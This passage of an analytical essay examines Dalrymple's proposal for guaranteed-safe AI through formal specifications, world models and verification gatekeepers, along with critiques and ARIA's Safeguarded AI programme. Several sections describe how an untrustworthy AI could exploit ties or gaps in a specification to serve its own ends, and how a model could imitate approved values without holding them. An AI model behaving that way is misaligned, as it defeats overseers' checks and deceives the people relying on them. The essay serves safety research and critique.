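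Dalrymple's main candidates for real features concern boundaries, and he credited his optimism largely to work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on formalising them. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of something from the outside, so that the two affect each other only through the blanket. A person's skin and sense organs are a rough example. The features would penalise a system for breaching such boundaries. According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple expected this to protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary and a system would have to cross it to intervene.

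### What the ceiling does to a search

A system that maximises total resources always has a reason to keep searching, and the search can turn up plans that exploit flaws in the score. With a capped feature, the system can stop searching once the feature reaches 0.

How much this helps depends on how common safe plans are. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is dangerous but scores 0 because the specification misses the danger. The system takes the first plan it finds that scores 0.

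| Share of plans that really are safe | Chance that the first plan to score 0 is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

Stopping early removes most of the danger of a long search if safe plans are common, but if they are rare, the system must consider so many plans that it will probably find a flawed one first. The last part of the hypothesis, that the features are feasible to satisfy, therefore matters for safety as well as usefulness.

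Optimisation pressure can also return if developers ask the system to make a score of 0 as likely as possible. The system can always seek a little more certainty, perhaps by locking the residents in their rooms so that nobody trips on the stairs. A fixed threshold, such as a probability of 0.999999, would give it a stopping point. The pressure would also return if the system had a second goal without a ceiling, such as making Maya as rich as possible while scoring 0, because it would then have a strong incentive to look for gaps in the feature.

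A commenter on the 2022 post warned that anything capable of finding a policy that passes would put "adversarial pressure" on the theorem. The commenter asked for a small example in which every passing policy optimises in some milder way. They reported that Dalrymple agreed such an example should be possible and had it on his list of things to demonstrate.

The ceiling also leaves ties between plans. Changing nothing and making everyone rich both score 0, so something else must choose between them, and an untrustworthy AI system could choose whichever plan served its own ends. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview with Dalrymple from July 2026, describes a remedy. People would specify a problem so tightly, with perhaps fifty tiebreakers, that only one answer is correct and the system can't hide anything in its choice. This seems workable for a delivery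 schedule. For a household, each tiebreaker would be another preference somebody had to state, and enough of them would add up to the full account of values that Q was meant to replace.

### Law as a precedent

Dalrymple's precedent for Q is the law. He credits its bright lines, such as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour rather than an instruction to "drive carefully", with reducing harm. The analogy is good in one respect, since people who disagree about how to live can accept the same criminal code because it mostly consists of prohibitions and leaves them free to do anything else. But Dalrymple's reply gave no evidence that formal wording reduced the harm. Police, courts and prosperity may account for much of the reduction.

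Courts also decide many questions that the wording of a law leaves open. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that legal rules have an "open texture". A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but whether it covers a child's electric toy car is unclear. Hart thought that lawmakers can't avoid such gaps, because they don't know every combination of facts that will arise and haven't settled what they want in cases they never imagined. When such a case comes up, a judge has to choose whether the rule applies.

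A formal specification gives a result even in cases its writers did not foresee. Suppose the rule is that a robot's arm must never strike a person, and a child is choking and needs a firm slap on the back. Formalizing the rule removes the ambiguity about whether the slap counts as a strike, but it doesn't ensure that anyone thought about choking when writing it.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield made a related argument about contracts in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). No contract covers everything, but contracts still work because law and shared norms supply the missing terms. A worker paid to move boxes will walk round a vase in the way, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded for moving boxes might knock it over. They proposed research on AI systems that can fill such gaps as people do, which would bring back human judgement as a way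 to interpret the formal text.

Dalrymple and colleagues have a partial answer in their example of a self-driving car. Its specification is a "rulebook" in which some rules take priority over others, so the car could cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist. This handles conflicts that somebody foresaw. When an unforeseen conflict leads to a bad outcome, engineers can amend the specification, as legislators amend laws. They can't do so if the outcome is the extinction that Q was supposed to prevent.

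### Where human judgement comes back

People have to make judgements at almost every stage of Dalrymple's 2022 plan. An agenda-setting system helps human representatives agree on which principles are open to negotiation. AI services called elicitors then help people express their wishes in the language of the world model. Somebody must choose the features and thresholds, such as whether the noise limit should be 80 or 85 decibels. The survey about birds and oil ponds shows why this stage needs careful questioning.

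The wishes will conflict, so a bargaining solver calculates how much each stakeholder would gain from each policy. It has to pick a Pareto-optimal one, meaning that no alternative would make somebody better off without making anyone worse off. Suppose Maya and Tom are considering three policies, all of which satisfy Q:

| Policy | Maya's gain | Tom's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
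| B | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Option C is ruled out because option B is better for both Maya and Tom. A and B are both Pareto-optimal. Adding the gains favours A, while multiplying them, as in John Nash's bargaining solution, favours B. Someone has to choose the rule, and Maya and Tom have to state their gains accurately, though each could benefit from exaggerating. Finally, the stakeholders vote on whether to deploy the result.

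Kolly and Segerie call this a "political bargain in place of outer alignment", where outer alignment means giving a system an objective that matches what people want. They ask whether the stakeholders would be countries, religions, companies or future generations, and how much weight each would get. Dalrymple accepted that his approach requires "saying something substantive" about who holds bargaining power, and mentioned citizens' assemblies and elected representatives. He also saw an advantage in the bargain, since governments and companies might be more willing to join a shared project if they knew how they would govern its results.

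Q can protect people from a bad bargain only if the stakeholders cannot bargain over Q itself. If the other stakeholders could vote to lower Lena's minimum, she would be no safer than under a simple majority vote. Kolly and Segerie hope that most stakeholders would put humanity's survival first and that deliberate searches for bad outcomes would expose harmful demands, but they are unsure how robust the approach is.

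### Measures that come apart from harm

Lena could keep her 20 units and still become poorer if prices doubled. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that Goodhart's law applies to stand-ins for harm, and conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate to stay reliable. This is a problem for Q, because much of its appeal is that it doesn't have to capture everything.

They suggest conservative conditions, which are sufficient but not necessary for safety. For example, a robot that never moves while anyone is in the room will not hit anybody, but it will do very little in a home where someone is usually in the room. They also point out that safety can be easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. Engineers can specify that a car must not collide with anything, even if they can't specify what it means for its cameras to recognise every object correctly.

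AI could also help, for instance by generating cases in which two candidate specifications give different results. If one version of the resource feature measured money and the other measured what the money could buy, their results would differ when prices rose, and people could say which result they preferred. As with TiCoder, the coding tool described earlier, people would only have to judge a concrete case, but this method won't reveal a mistake that both versions share.

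Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what a system should optimise for. The comparison is fair for reward models, which are also proxies, but it doesn't show that anyone can make Q accurate enough.

### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the lander's software wouldn't make it fail. The proof didn't cover the landing itself or the possibility of a transistor burning out. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

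He thinks most serious threats from AI are too complicated to model. Predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, leading researchers simulated only 20 minutes of a very simple cell's life. Even a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser would not show that the actual machine matched the one in the proof and had no hidden defects or back doors.

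A commenter replied that Dickson had criticised a much harder task than the one the paper proposes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and proving that doesn't require simulating a body. The paper also accepts upper bounds on the probability of harm, whereas Dickson describes its aim as a failure rate of zero. The narrower guarantee is more realistic, but it wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list of prohibited pathogens.

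Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies to the general objection. They first point out that a guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model should satisfy it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

over n steps. Suppose the household robot takes one step a second for an hour, so n is 3,600. With ε at one in 10,000, the guarantee is only about 70%. To reach 0.999999, ε would have to be about three in ten billion. The real risk may be much smaller than these figures suggest, because most errors in a model don't injure anyone, but the formula shows how quickly small doubts weaken a strong guarantee.

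The model also doesn't need to predict people in detail. If a toddler can run at up to two metres a second and the robot's arm takes half a second to stop, the robot can begin stopping whenever she comes within a metre. The guarantee then holds wherever she runs, but the robot must prepare for things she will almost never do.

The second reply is that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker than it looks because the system's model might be accurate but impossible for people to read. Causing harm also usually takes less knowledge than ruling it out, as when an arsonist starts a fire without being able to predict how it will spread.

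Finally, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This seems right and is a good reason to build such models, but it doesn't justify calling the result a guarantee. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) similarly says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that he likes formal verification but that many papers on it substantially over-claim.

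### What the Safeguarded AI programme does now

The programme that grew out of Dalrymple's plan has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that first checks the AI's output against a specification.

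AI progress disrupted this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped choosing teams for the machine-learning strand because he had come to expect that ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the abilities those teams were supposed to develop. He thought he would probably have selected nobody. Ammann's updated thesis (May 2026) confirms that the programme cancelled the strand and moved its £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and verification.

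Ammann's thesis also says that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives a related reason for the change: events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The programme dropped a planned funding round for systems that control physical processes and turned first to cybersecurity.

Formal methods have a much better record there. Ammann cites an American defence programme in which verified software, such as the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. In late 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. These projects could show that AI makes verification practical for large systems. They would be only weak evidence for the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, because engineers can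 specify which messages a firewall should block without defining harm to a person.

A smaller part of the programme still addresses the harder question of how people should choose acceptable risks. It covers ways for diverse groups to deliberate over safety specifications, and ways to combine their preferences when those preferences are only partly known. Ammann wants the specifications to end up "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". That standard resembles idealised human judgement more than a list of bright lines, although she wants real institutions to pursue it.

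### A stopgap, and Dalrymple's later views

Dalrymple presented Q as a temporary measure. In the comments on his 2022 post, he wrote that he would prefer to trust AI systems as something like virtuous moral agents, but feared that nobody would work out how before someone built artificial general intelligence. He called his plan a compromise and accepted that "something like more ambitious value learning" would be necessary in the long run to keep humanity from wasting most of its potential. He suggested limiting the system's top-level policy to some number of decades. Kolly and Segerie describe a more modest hope, that Q could keep people safe for a few weeks until someone found a better solution, and they warn that relying on it for decades could be risky.

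He now thinks the more ambitious approach is going well. In January 2026, in a dialogue published as *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (Vals and davidad), he said that current AI systems seem likely to be "in the right basin", meaning that further reflection and improvement would probably lead them towards good values. He also expects different people's values to converge under coherent extrapolation, which would remove one of the main objections to CEV. According to the Center for Humane Technology, he started his own alignment initiative in April 2026.

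His views on how to instruct AI have changed too. In the dialogue, he calls natural language the most effective way for people to tell language models how to be. He prefers it to writing formal reward specifications and to having people give rewards directly. He wants an AI system to judge instead, starting from a written constitution. He still distrusts scores that a system can push ever higher, and describes optimising single-dimensional measures of the world as "essentially, the root of all evil".

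He still objects to relying on human judgement, since he would hand much of the judging to AI. He also still sees a use for formal verification. In the podcast interview, he compares unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers can put in a containment vessel and still use. The AI system would produce software and proofs that the software meets certain criteria, and people would deploy only the software. The Cognitive Revolution reports that he has given up on the world coordinating to make everyone use AI this way. He now hopes that well-intentioned AI systems will use the same tools to prove things to each other and band together against dangerous ones.

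He puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5%, down from over 70% in 2022. His confidence rests largely on his own conversations with models, and he admits this evidence is so personal that he "can't even transfer" it. He encourages listeners to try such conversations themselves. But as the podcast's AI-written introduction acknowledges, a model that had learned to imitate what wise people approve of would probably impress listeners just as much as one with good values.
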